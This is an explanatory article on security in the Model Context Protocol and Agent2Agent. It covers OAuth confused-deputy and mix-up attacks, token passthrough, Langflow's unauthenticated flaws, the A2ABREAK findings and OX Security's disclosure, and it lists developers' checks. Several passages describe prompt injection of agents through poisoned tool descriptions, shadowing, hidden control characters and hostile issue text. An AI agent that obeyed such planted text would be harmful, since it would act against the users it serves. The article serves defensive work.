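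The attack begins with an ordinary sign-in. An honest user connects to the intermediary, which sends the user's browser to the storage service. The service asks the user to let the intermediary access the files. Once the user agrees, the service saves a cookie, a small record in the browser, so that it doesn't have to ask again.

Later, an attacker registers a new client with the intermediary, using a return address the attacker controls. The attacker persuades the user to open a link that starts a sign-in for this client. The intermediary forwards the request to the storage service under its usual identity. The storage service finds the cookie showing that the user has already approved the intermediary, so it does not ask again. It sends its approval back to the intermediary, which issues a code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for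 an access token and can then reach the user's files.

The user had agreed to let the intermediary into the storage service, but nobody checked whether the user also wanted to let the attacker's client use the intermediary. The storage service could not have checked, because it could not tell the intermediary's clients apart. The operating system was in a similar position with Hardy's compiler.

Only the intermediary could have made the missing check. The official guidance requires such a server to get the user's consent for each client before forwarding a request to the other service. The consent page must name the client and show the address where the approval will be sent. The address is probably more useful than the name, because an attacker can register a client under any name.

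### A token passed on to another service

An intermediary also needs a token for the service behind it, and its developers may be tempted to reuse the one the client sent. Suppose the ticket server sometimes needs an invoice from a billing service. The worker's client could send the ticket server a token for the billing service, and the ticket server could attach that token to its own request without examining it. The MCP guidance calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

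The token is valid and has the right audience, so it passes the billing service's first check. The service may also limit how many requests each program can make, or watch for unusual activity by a particular program. It recognises programs by their tokens, so these checks treat the ticket server's requests as coming from the worker's client. If a bug makes the ticket server request thousands of invoices, the billing service's log will attribute those requests to the client. The ticket server's log may be no more accurate, because its code never established whose token it was passing on.

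Token passthrough also makes a stolen token more useful. A thief can send it through the ticket server, and the billing service will receive requests from a familiar machine. The danger is greater if several services accept tokens issued for one another, because a thief can then steal a token from the least secure service and use it at the rest. Each service can prevent this reuse by checking the token's audience.

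The ticket server therefore has to reject the billing token that the client sent and obtain a separate one. The billing service can then recognise the ticket server and apply the right limits. The billing service also has to check the token's audience, in case another intermediary breaks this rule. The worker and the client can do little, because they can't see what the ticket server does with a token it receives.

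A separate token gives the ticket server authority that doesn't come directly from the worker and may cover invoices the worker isn't allowed to see. If the ticket server doesn't check the worker's permissions before each request, it becomes a confused deputy again.

Clients can lose credentials too. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious server could redirect the sign-in exchange in the official Python library for MCP and influence where the client sent its credentials. The missing check was again on the client's side, in the library itself, so developers who used it could have inherited the flaw without making any mistake in their own code. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix.

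### No credentials required

These rules about tokens apply only if a server requires one. MCP makes authorization optional, and some servers have let anyone connect.

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, and it can act as an MCP server that offers those workflows as tools to other applications. IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin on four flaws in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), they affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM rated two of them 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker needed no account to exploit either. One let the attacker bypass authentication, and the other let the attacker run code on the server. IBM says attackers could exploit the second through the MCP function that lists a server's tools.

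Langflow had an automatic login setting that signed visitors in as superusers, with full administrative powers, without asking for a password. It was on by default, although its description warned that it "should only be used in development environments". IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint*, a bulletin about an earlier flaw, explains that anyone who could reach the server over a network could get a superuser token that lasted 365 days.

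The October bulletin describes one of the new flaws as an incomplete repair of automatic login. Trent (2026) says in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier fixes had shortened the life of the token but still gave it to anonymous callers. A shorter life limits how long an attacker can use a stolen or wrongly issued token, but an anonymous caller could presumably have requested another.

The missing check was authentication, which Langflow's developers could have required from the start. Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, turns automatic login off by default and fixes all four flaws. People running Langflow servers could take some precautions, such as turning automatic login off themselves or keeping the server off the public internet. But IBM did not state whether turning off automatic login was enough to protect older versions, and it offered no workaround for anyone who couldn't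 upgrade.

Attackers have exploited Langflow's flaws in real systems, which makes this evidence stronger than a laboratory demonstration. The Hacker News counts six earlier Langflow vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. Trent adds that criminals used one of them, also a case of missing authentication, in ransomware campaigns. Neither of the two critical flaws from October was in the catalogue at the end of that month.

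### Agent2Agent

The same kinds of gap appear in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol designed for a different purpose. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 as an open standard that lets agents from different organisations find each other and hand over tasks. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over its governance two months later. An agent might use MCP to query its own company's database and A2A to ask another company's agent for a compliance review.

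Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, looked for flaws in the A2A specification itself. With the help of a language model, they turned its text into 929 formal statements and used these to map the 37 states an exchange can be in and the 76 transitions between those states. They then searched the map for harmful paths, assuming that every participant, including the attacker, had a genuine identity, obeyed every rule and turned on every optional safeguard. Any attack that remained possible would therefore result from the specification, not from a programmer's mistake.

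They found eleven such vulnerabilities. One concerns contexts, which in A2A are stored conversations that can span several tasks and may accumulate business data or earlier approvals. The specification ties each task to the party that created it but does not record an owner for a context. A server can therefore follow every rule and still let one client's request draw on another client's conversation. The agent that stores the context could check whether the caller owns it, and the researchers want the specification to require this check unless the owner has chosen to share the context. MCP's guidance on state handles follows the same principle.

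Chains of agents create another vulnerability. Suppose a user gives a task to one agent, which passes part of it to a second, which passes part of that to a third. The third agent needs permission to use an outside service, so it sends a request for approval back along the chain. In A2A, each agent can identify only the agent directly before it. To the user, the request appears to come from the first agent, and the protocol provides no way to find out which agent made it. The user may approve a request from an unknown agent, believing it came from a familiar one.

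The problem remains even if each agent in the chain authenticates its neighbour perfectly. Google's Agent Development Kit repository had a similar weakness. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record that travels with the task and names the original requester and every agent that has handled it. They also propose restricting each credential to one service and one holder, so that an agent in the middle could not reuse it.

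These findings concern the A2A specification and don't show that anyone has attacked a working A2A system. A careful developer can add an ownership check that the specification doesn't require. The method also produced some false alarms. Of 17 candidate vulnerabilities, the automated review accepted 16. Three of the researchers then confirmed 11 by hand, discarding one duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented. They report an F1 score, which combines false alarms with missed cases, of 84.6 per cent. But they had no independent list of A2A's flaws, so they couldn't tell from the score how many the method missed.

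For three of the eleven, including the two described here, the researchers built separate mathematical models and used software to search them for violations. The software found a violation in each model, but found none after the researchers added the proposed safeguard. They reported the problems with contexts and chains to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification.

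A single developer can add an owner to each context on a server and immediately protect that server's clients. A record of who started a chain of requests, however, is useful only if every agent in the chain passes it on in a form the others can verify, and those agents may belong to companies that have never dealt with each other. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the protocol has to define this record, because no single developer can supply it.

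## The view that the protocol and its libraries should enforce security

Some security researchers go further than Lotfi and colleagues. They want a protocol's designers and library maintainers to take over even the checks that developers could write themselves, because thousands of developers won't all write them correctly.

Developers usually build MCP software on an official library, or software development kit (SDK), which handles the protocol's messages. On the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month across its four main libraries. This figure greatly exceeds the number of developers because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but a few maintainers still write code that runs in a very large number of products. If they leave out a check, each product lacks it until its own developers notice.

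Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* supports this argument. It says that many vulnerabilities come from patterns that several official libraries share, so when someone reports a flaw in one library, its maintainers look for it in the others and try to release the fixes together. When the Python library's maintainers fixed its sign-in flaw, they removed a weakness that many products could have inherited.

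Supporters of this view also distrust written advice. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, says in VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* that "guidance is not an architectural control". He thinks a failure found in so many independent products is no longer a developer's mistake. Turning off Langflow's automatic login by default, for example, protects even the people who never read the written warning about it.

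### OX Security's disclosure

The application security company OX Security made the best-known case for this view in April 2026, in research on how the official libraries start local servers. A host starts a local server by running a command stored in its configuration. The libraries run that command without checking that it starts an MCP server. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this an architectural decision that every developer who uses the libraries inherits, and says it lets attackers run their own commands on vulnerable systems.

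The danger depends on who controls the configuration. On a programmer's laptop, it is normally the programmer, who can run any command anyway. But some companies' products let users set up MCP servers through a web page, and the configured command then runs on the company's machine. OX argues that developers should treat any outside input to this configuration as untrusted, and that most of them can't be expected to discover this on their own. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers say in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

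OX reported that the problem reaches more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. According to VentureBeat, the researchers found the 7,000 by scanning public internet addresses for servers with local start-up active, then extrapolated to 200,000. The 200,000 figure deserves much less weight because it is nearly 29 times the number they observed. A server found in the scan isn't necessarily open to attack, since an outsider must also be able to influence its configuration.

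The researchers' direct tests are more convincing. They ran commands on six live services with paying customers, sent more than 30 reports to the developers of affected products, and counted ten resulting CVEs rated high or critical. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) adds that few developers had tried to filter the commands, and that OX bypassed the filters of some who had. This is good evidence that many teams had independently left the same gap.

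OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem in the official libraries. It suggested that the libraries accept only commands on an approved list, or start only servers described in a manifest, a file of declared settings. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX also reports that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for cleaning up the input.

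VentureBeat says that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record, but ITPro quotes a longer statement to OX, in which Anthropic says this is not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reasoning applies to a code editor that asks its user before changing a configuration file, provided the user understands what the change will do, but not to a web service that accepts configuration from its visitors, because the person who approves the command may be the attacker.

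Nine days after OX first contacted Anthropic in January 2026, the company updated its security policy to advise caution with the software that starts local servers. OX said this fixed nothing, while Rees called it a meaningful step. The MCP project's policy now explains that anyone who runs a malicious local server has already let it execute code, so the library isn't meant to protect the client from it. The policy also states that the local connection "is not a sandbox". People who run local servers with reduced privileges must enforce that restriction themselves.

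Other vendors mostly agreed with Anthropic. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, called the behaviour expected, and CSO Online reports that the maintainers of FastMCP, another framework, took the same position. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* also names Microsoft, and says the vendors mainly argued for flexibility, because a universal standard shouldn't limit what developers can build. Some maintainers declined to change their products because users had to approve configuration changes, or because the commands ran inside a sandbox. The developers of LiteLLM, DocsGPT and Bisheng, however, released fixes for their own products.

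The technical objection to OX's proposal is serious. As VentureBeat describes it, this part of MCP exists to launch programs, so a restriction would either stop it from working or move the danger into whatever program it launched. OX's researchers bypassed the lists of approved commands in two products, which supports the point about moving the danger. An approved program may be able to start other programs, and a list in the official library would have the same weakness.

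A more modest default, with the library keeping local start-up off until a developer turns it on, would avoid most of this objection. CSO Online describes products that offered their users only remote servers but had left local start-up enabled underneath. Those products would have been safe under this default, and developers of desktop applications that need local start-up could still have deliberately turned it on.

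OX also overstates how quickly changing the libraries would help when it says this would instantly protect everyone downstream. OpenCode, for example, stayed vulnerable long after the maintainers of a package it used had fixed the problem. A library fix reaches users only after each product's developers adopt it and the users install the update. Adopting a library fix is still far less work than having every team find and repair the flaw on its own.

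### Authorization, version by version

For remote servers, MCP's designers have taken on much more of the security work. The first version, in November 2024, had no authorization framework, so developers who wanted users to sign in had to devise their own method. The Model Context Protocol changelog records the addition, on March 26, 2025, of a framework based on OAuth 2.1, which gave servers a standard way to refuse callers without a valid token.

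OAuth 2.1 also protects the code that a client exchanges for an access token after the user signs in. It uses a method called PKCE to stop an attacker who intercepts the code from exchanging it first. The client creates a secret before the sign-in begins and sends only a value computed from it. The client must present the secret itself when it exchanges the code, so an attacker who has only the code can't get a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

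According to Parecki (2025), the June 18, 2025 version of the protocol no longer required MCP servers to issue tokens or handle sign-in, because a separate authorization server did both. A company could use its existing sign-in service, and the developer of a small ticket server no longer had to write code that handled passwords. The MCP server now publishes information that identifies which authorization server the client should use.

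The same version required clients to name the server for which they wanted a token. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025), this was meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The ticket server can then reject a token that the worker's client obtained for a hostile server. But according to the specification, this benefit depends on whether the authorization server supports writing the intended server (the "audience") into the token.

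On November 25, 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification added incremental consent, which lets a client start with few permissions and request more when a server indicates they are needed. A worker who only reads tickets then has a token that can't delete them, which limits the damage if someone steals the token. Support for OpenID Connect, another common sign-in standard, made authorization servers easier to find, which mainly helped different products work together.

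The November version also introduced client ID metadata documents, a new way for clients to identify themselves. Previously, a client could register automatically with an authorization server under any name. With the new method, the client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes the client's details. An impostor would need control of that address to pose as the client. The method works less well for clients that run on the user's own computer, because any program there can receive replies at the computer's local address. The specification recommends extra warnings for these clients.

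The revision of July 28, 2026 addressed mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who controls one of the authorization servers that a client uses gets the client to send that server a code that an honest one issued. Lauber (2026) proposed the remedy in March. The honest server includes its own identifier, known as the issuer, in its reply. Before handing over the code, the client compares this identifier with that of the server where it began the sign-in, and stops if they differ.

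The maintainers' claim on their blog that this closes the hole is a little too confident. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, clients MUST check the issuer if it is present, but authorization servers only SHOULD include it. MCP's designers can set requirements for MCP clients, but the authorization server is often an existing product that serves many other applications, and its developers may take years to add a feature.

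The July revision also requires a client to store its credentials under the issuer that supplied them and never use them with another issuer. If a server switches to a different authorization server, the client must register again with the new one. Without these rules, a malicious server could name its own authorization server, and a client that didn't check the issuer might send it credentials from a legitimate one. The older method of automatic registration still works, but the maintainers have deprecated it and plan to remove it in a future version.

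These rules solve problems with sign-in, and they belong in a common standard because the client, the MCP server and the authorization server all have to follow the same procedure. They remain optional, however, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that local servers should not use them. Tigera, a network security company, welcomes the July changes in *MCP’s Auth Hardening* but points out that they concern how a client authenticates to a server. The specification does not cover decisions about each request or records of who delegated what to whom. Even when the right token reaches the right ticket server, the server's developer still has to decide whether this worker may read ticket 4183.

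The rules have also given developers new input to check. To find the authorization server, a client fetches web addresses that the MCP server supplies. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that a malicious server could supply addresses inside a private network, exposing the client to server-side request forgery (SSRF). Client ID metadata documents create the same risk for authorization servers, because the authorization server fetches an address chosen by an unknown client. The guidance requires clients running on a server to consider the risk, but only recommends specific protections, such as blocking private addresses and checking redirects.

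### What the July 2026 revision left to developers

Until July 2026, a client and a remote server could begin with an introductory exchange and then share a session, a series of requests that the server recognised by a common identifier. This was inconvenient for large services, because a company that ran its server on 50 machines had to send each request to a machine that held the session or keep the sessions in shared storage. The new version removed sessions, and each request now carries everything the protocol requires, so any machine can respond to it.

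Many tasks still take several calls, so servers need a way to keep track of them. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed using state handles for this. The maintainers found that handles worked better than hidden sessions because the model can see the handle and use it with different tools. But an identifier that used to travel in a header now appears in the model's context and in the arguments of its calls.

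Suppose the ticket server lets agents build up a report over several calls and gives one worker the handle "report 58". Another worker could guess that handle and ask for the report. If the server checks only that the handle is valid, it will open the first worker's report for the second. The official guidance says that servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends using random handles that nobody can guess and storing each one with the user's identity from the verified token. The server can then reject the second worker's request even if that worker has obtained the handle.

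Session identifiers carried a similar risk, and the earlier guidance covered their theft too. Now, however, each server's developers design their own handles and decide how long they last. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, says this "puts more responsibility on tool authors", and warns that a handle with unlimited power merely moves the risk from one layer to another. A server without authorization has no verified user to tie a handle to, so it can only make handles hard to guess and let them expire.

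A shared library could generate random handles, but it can't fully solve this problem because only the server's developer knows whether a report belongs to one worker or a whole department.

Another change affects gateways, the services through which an organisation can pass all its agents' traffic. Clients must now put the request type and tool name in the headers of each web request, as well as in the body. The gateway can then read them faster, without opening the body. A company could use the headers to let agents search tickets but not delete them.

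The gateway rule fails if a request's header and body disagree. If the header named the search tool and the body named the deletion tool, the request would pass the gateway, and a server that read only the body would delete the ticket. Somebody therefore has to compare the two, and the specification defines an error for a mismatch. This check suits a shared library because it requires no knowledge of tickets or users, the correct answer is always the same, and a maintainer can write it once for every server that uses the library. Before relying on headers in its gateway rules, an organisation should confirm that its servers make this comparison.

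The July revision also made MCP Apps an official extension. It lets a server supply part of the user interface by sending an HTML page, which the host displays inside the conversation. The Agentic AI Foundation says that the page runs in a sandboxed frame, and that anything the user does there goes through the same consent and audit procedure as an ordinary tool call. Host developers have to build both protections correctly. The frame limits what the page's code can reach, but the server still decides what the page shows, so a host should make clear which parts of the screen are its own.

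Some of the new features help developers who want to be careful. A server can now interrupt a call to request more information, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says on the maintainers' blog that this will let Supabase's tools ask for confirmation before they run a query that deletes data. The server still relies on the client to put that question to a person.

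No change in the July changelog requires a client to compare a tool's description with the one the user approved. The revision would make this comparison easier, since it recommends that servers list their tools in a consistent order. If maintainers put pinning in the client libraries, as Invariant Labs recommended, every host that used them would have a defence against changes after approval. But legitimate updates would then interrupt users more often, which may be one reason to leave the choice to each host.

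### Signed messages and admission checks

Other proposals would let clients and servers prove more about what they send. The NSA recommends digital signatures, which the sender computes from the message with a private key and the receiver checks with the matching public key.

Encryption already protects a message between two machines, but a gateway usually decrypts each message and encrypts it again before passing it on, so a compromised gateway could change the text. A signature stays with the message, so the receiver could detect the change. The receiver needs a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to which sender. The signed message also needs a date or serial number, because an attacker can resend a genuine message and its signature will still be valid.

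Two proposals from 2026 would take MCP further in this direction. SMCP, proposed in February, is a secured version of the protocol that would require both sides to prove their identity and would pass security information along with requests. Attested server admission, proposed in May, would require a server to present an attestation before a host lets it connect. An attestation is a signed statement from a party the host trusts, for instance that a reviewer has approved a particular version of the server's code.

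Information about a request's origin could have shown that the request in the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit repository came from an outsider. Admission checks could have helped with postmark-mcp. A host that accepted only a reviewed version of the package could have refused version 1.0.16 until someone had looked at the new code, though the reviewer would still have had to notice one added line.

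The value of an attestation therefore depends on how well the signer has checked the server. OX tested this indirectly by submitting a harmless demonstration server to 11 MCP server registries. VentureBeat reports that nine accepted it without a security review. A signature from one of those nine would have proved only that the registry had listed the server, but a user might easily have taken it as proof that the server was safe.

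A thorough review before admitting the server would not have stopped the GitHub attack, because the server was GitHub's own and would have passed. Signatures would not have stopped it either, because a signature on the hostile issue would have been valid, as would one on the hostile WhatsApp description. A host could use signed information about where text came from to restrict what the agent does next, but someone would still have to write those restrictions.

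## The view that developers of clients and servers must do the checking

MCP's maintainers expect the developers of hosts, clients and servers to write most restrictions of this kind, because those developers know things that can't be written into a general protocol. The company that runs the ticket server knows which department owns ticket 4183. The developer of the chat app can find out who is signed in, what that person typed and whether anyone is there to answer a question. MCP carries the same kinds of message for a hospital, a bank and a hobbyist's weather service, and no single rule about what an agent may send to whom would suit all of them.

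Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, only the host has the full conversation, so a server can't check whether a call fits that conversation. The host, however, can't check whether a record belongs to the caller. The specification's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026) leaves the form of any approval to the host. A chat app can ask its user to approve or reject a call, but an agent that sorts tickets overnight has nobody to ask, so it needs other limits.

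Developers can also act sooner than the protocol's designers. A developer who notices a missing check in the ticket server can add it the same day. In November 2026 the protocol's maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol Blog that they would publish a new version every six months, with the next one due on March 30, 2027. Planning starts eight months before a regular release, and a proposal that isn't ready has to wait for a later one.

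The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, gives this view some outside support. It lists 34 threats and classes only seven as specific to MCP, eight as familiar threats that take a new form with MCP, and 19 as conventional weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and excessive permissions, for which developers already have remedies. The count doesn't measure how much harm each threat causes, however, and prompt injection and tool poisoning are not among the conventional ones. The guide also isn't fully independent of the protocol's designers, since one of its three editors works for Anthropic.

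The NSA agrees that much depends on developers but treats this as a weakness, describing MCP's security as uneven and "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The maintainers' division of labour works only if developers know which checks they are responsible for.

### What a server's developer has to check

In these lists, MUST and SHOULD come from the specification or the security guide its maintainers publish with it. "Outside advice" marks a rule that comes only from other organizations, such as the Coalition for Secure AI, the NSA or the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance for software developers.

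- Authenticate every request (MUST, for servers that use authorization). The Model Context Protocol rules require such a server to check the token on every web request, not just the first, and reject any token that is invalid or out of date. Without this check, anybody who can reach the server can use its tools, as with Langflow. The NSA reports that many implementations have no authentication at all.

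- Accept only tokens issued for this server (MUST). If the ticket server accepted any genuine token, the operator of another service could reuse a token that a worker's client had sent there.

- Never pass a client's token on (MUST NOT). Token passthrough undermines the next service's limits and confuses its logs. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends token exchange instead. The ticket server shows the worker's token to the authorization server and gets a new one for the billing service. The new token can identify both the worker and the ticket server, so the billing service can apply the worker's permissions and record which program acted for whom.

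- Check the user's own rights (MUST). A token may show that the worker let the client read tickets, but not which tickets the worker is allowed to see. The Model Context Protocol security guide lists it as a common mistake to rely on the permissions named in a token without any further check on the server. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a flaw at Asana, which makes project-management software, that let data cross between customers in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 organisations.

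- Tie state handles to an identity (SHOULD; a server MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication). This prevents one worker from opening another's report by guessing its handle. The server has to take the user's ID from the verified token, because a caller could put any ID in an argument.

- Validate arguments by meaning as well as type (MUST validate; outside advice on how far to go). The specification doesn't define how thorough validation has to be. The NSA wants servers to consider where and how they will use each value. It gives the example of a calculator tool with an argument for context. An attacker could use that argument to make the tool read or write files, even though the sum and the answer look normal.

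- Check where outgoing addresses really lead (outside advice). This prevents server-side request forgery (SSRF), as in Google's MCP Toolbox. For addresses in a tool's arguments, the specification has only the general duty to validate inputs, but the precautions that the Model Context Protocol security guide gives for sign-in addresses would work there too. The guide refers developers to OWASP's advice on SSRF and warns them not to write their own address checks, which often miss unusual ways of writing an address. The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only listed destinations.

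The Coalition for Secure AI says developers neglect to check arguments because they assume that input is safe once it has passed through a language model. The model changes the wording but doesn't remove anything harmful. The coalition advises against tools that depend on the model to enforce a limit. It prefers narrow tools, such as one that runs a fixed database query with a few blanks to fill in, over a tool that runs any query the model writes. A narrow tool also makes validation easier, because the developer knows what each blank is for.

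### How a server recognises its own tokens

The audience check depends on three programs. When the worker signs in, the client must give the authorization server the ticket server's web address, both when it asks for permission and when it requests the token. The authorization server writes that address into the token as the audience. On every request, the ticket server compares the audience with its own address and returns an error if they differ.

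Under the Model Context Protocol, a client also MUST NOT send a server any token from a different authorization server. This rule is not enough within a company, where many servers may share one authorization server and only the audience distinguishes their tokens.

Some authorization servers don't write an audience into their tokens. Clients still have to name the intended server, so that the audience check will work if the authorization server adds support later. The Model Context Protocol rules require the MCP server to confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it, or to reject the token. The MCP server's developer therefore has to make up for a feature the authorization server lacks.

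A missing audience check is also easy to overlook, because honest users can sign in and work normally without it. A developer will notice the omission only by testing whether the server refuses a token issued for a different service.

The check doesn't help if a thief steals a token for the ticket server itself. To limit the damage, the specification recommends that authorization servers issue tokens that expire quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends a method called DPoP, in which the client uses a private key with each request to prove that the token belongs to it. A thief who had only the token could not provide that proof.

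### What a client's developer has to check

Many of these duties fall on the developers of the host, since the client is part of it.

- Treat descriptions, annotations and results as untrusted (MUST for annotations, unless the server is trusted; SHOULD validate results). The specification's overview gives a similar warning about descriptions, but without a capitalised keyword. The Coalition for Secure AI applies the rule to everything a server returns, including questions that it asks the user. The model still has to read this text, so in practice distrust means limiting what the text can cause. Otherwise a poisoned description or a hostile bug report can direct the agent.

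- Pin tool descriptions and show any changes (outside advice, from Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits). A user's approval applies only to the text the user had a chance to read. Pinning prevents a server from replacing a harmless description with a hostile one.

- Validate addresses and issuers during sign-in (MUST). Under the Model Context Protocol security guide, a client may open only ordinary web addresses and MUST NOT use a command-line program to open them. The ban on command-line programs directly addresses the flaw in mcp-remote and OpenCode. The client also has to compare the authorization server's identifier with the one it recorded, which prevents mix-up attacks.

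- Keep servers apart (a design principle; SHOULD for tool names). Two servers can each offer a tool called "search", so a client should add its own label for the server to each tool's name. Model Context Protocol warns clients not to use the name that a server reports for itself, because another server may have the same one. Clear labels help prevent the agent from calling an impostor's tool by mistake. They don't prevent shadowing, in which one server's description misleads the model about another server's tool.

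- Run local servers in a sandbox (SHOULD). Without one, a malicious server can read the user's private files. If a client lets users install a local server with one click, it MUST first show them the exact command in full and get their approval. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that containers, a common way to package servers, are not a strong security barrier, and suggests adding stronger isolation. A sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because sending email was that server's job.

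- Ask before consequential actions (SHOULD). The host should show the user the arguments before it makes a sensitive call, so that an agent can't silently send data to a stranger. Many hosts let users turn these requests off. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore suggests that servers request confirmation themselves before risky actions.

The sign-in rules for the issuer check are precise. The client MUST compare the two identifiers character by character, so even a difference in capital letters or a final slash counts as a mismatch. If the authorization server has announced that it includes its identifier, the client MUST reject a reply without one. If the server has not announced this and sends no identifier, the client proceeds, which leaves a gap for older products. The Model Context Protocol authorization page says a future version should close this gap by requiring the identifier.

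Most of the strict rules for clients concern tasks like this, where the right answer doesn't depend on the user or the data. A tester can confirm that a client compares two identifiers correctly. It is much harder to test whether a host trusts a tool description too much, or whether it asks for approval at the right moments. The specification mostly makes recommendations about the host's decisions, but those decisions matter more in attacks that use text.

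### How pinning works

Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* is an open-source program that adds pinning to hosts that lack it. The user configures the host to start the protector, and gives the protector a server's launch command or web address. Messages between the host and the server then pass through the protector.

When the user first connects to a server, the protector asks them to approve the server's configuration, including the tool descriptions and any general instructions to the model. It saves the approved version and compares it with what the server sends later. If anything differs, the protector blocks tool calls until the user approves the new version. Security engineers call this trust on first use.

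In the WhatsApp demonstration, the protector would have detected that the description of the random-fact tool had changed. But blocking calls to that tool would not have been enough, because the agent never had to call it. To stop shadowing, a pinning program also has to keep the changed description from reaching the model.

The first approval is only as reliable as the user's review. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*, the company's page about its MCP tools and research, explains how descriptions can use control characters to hide text from a user in a terminal window while the model still reads it. The protector replaces these characters with visible markers. It can also scan descriptions with LlamaFirewall, a Meta toolkit that looks for prompt injection, though such a scanner can miss a hostile description.

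If neither the user nor the scanner notices anything wrong, pinning preserves the hostile description along with the rest. Trail of Bits recommends pinning against poisoned descriptions in general because it prevents unauthorized changes, but a description that was hostile from the start can do harm without changing.

Pinning also misses hostile text in tool results. The issue in the GitHub attack reached the agent through a tool whose description hadn't changed. A client can't pin results, because users call tools to get information they don't already have. Trail of Bits lists filtering and quarantine as the controls for these attacks. The protector can hold back a result until the user has reviewed it, but only if the filter recognises it as suspicious.

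"Pinning" can also mean recording a server's certificate or digital fingerprint on the first connection to make sure that later connections reach the same server, as Trail of Bits describes it in its FAQ. This protects against impostors, but not against a description that changes after approval, because the same server sends both the original and the changed version. An organisation choosing a security product should ask exactly what it pins.

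Legitimate changes cause false alarms. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to list different tools for users with different permissions. If the worker's manager grants permission to delete tickets, a deletion tool may appear in the list, and a strict pinning program will ask for approval again. A user who has approved ten harmless updates may not read the eleventh carefully. Hosts could make updates easier to review by highlighting only the words that have changed.

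### Why tool annotations are only hints

Servers attach labels called annotations to their tools. The four that describe behaviour indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether any changes it makes could be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat the same call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties or content. If the developer sets none of these, the client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

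In a post on the Model Context Protocol Blog, the maintainers recall that before MCP adopted annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. A malicious server, for example, can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

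A false label is dangerous only if it leads the host to apply fewer checks. If an unknown server labels a tool destructive, the host can safely act on the label, since the worst result is an unnecessary question to the user. If the server labels a tool read-only, the host should ignore the label unless it has some other reason to trust the server.

The maintainers suggest that a company could base its rules on annotations from its own servers and treat those from an unknown server as information only. They admit that most clients don't make this distinction and trust whatever the user has installed. According to the same post, no client lets users filter tools by their annotations or shows the annotations when it asks for approval. The nearest equivalent is the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17 per cent of users have turned on.

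Annotations can mislead even when developers write them honestly. The developer of the ticket server might say that its tool deals only with internal content, because the tickets are in the company's own database. But customers write the tickets, and for this purpose who wrote the text matters more than where it is stored. The maintainers point out that "external" can mean different things depending on where a server runs, and recommend treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content.

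A label on one tool also can't show whether the agent's tools together make up Willison's "lethal trifecta". The host has information on all the connected tools, so it could treat a conversation as contaminated once the agent has read outside content, and require approval before the agent sends anything out. When the maintainers wrote the post, they were considering five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data.

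Better labels would help a host decide when to be careful, but they would not enforce anything. The maintainers say that a developer who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data should use a sandbox or network controls.

### Ticket 4182 with every check in place

Suppose the developers of the chat app and both servers follow all these rules. The worker again asks the app to summarise ticket 4182 and send the summary to the billing team. The request doesn't need a state handle, but it passes through most of the other checks.

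| Stage | Check | Attack stopped | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client signs in to the ticket server | Client validates the web address and issuer, and doesn't open the address through a command-line program | A sign-in address that runs a program; a mix-up between authorization servers | MUST |
| Host starts any local server | Host runs it in a sandbox | A server that reads unrelated private files | SHOULD |
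| Tool lists arrive | Client compares them with the approved versions | A description changed after approval | Outside advice |
| Model calls the ticket tool | Ticket server checks the token's audience | Reuse of a token from another service | MUST |
| Ticket server looks up the ticket | Ticket server checks the number and the worker's rights | A request for another department's ticket | MUST |
| Ticket server fetches an attachment | Ticket server checks the destination and every redirect | A request that leads to the payroll system | Outside advice |
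| Ticket text returns | Client checks the format and length | A malformed or oversized result | SHOULD |
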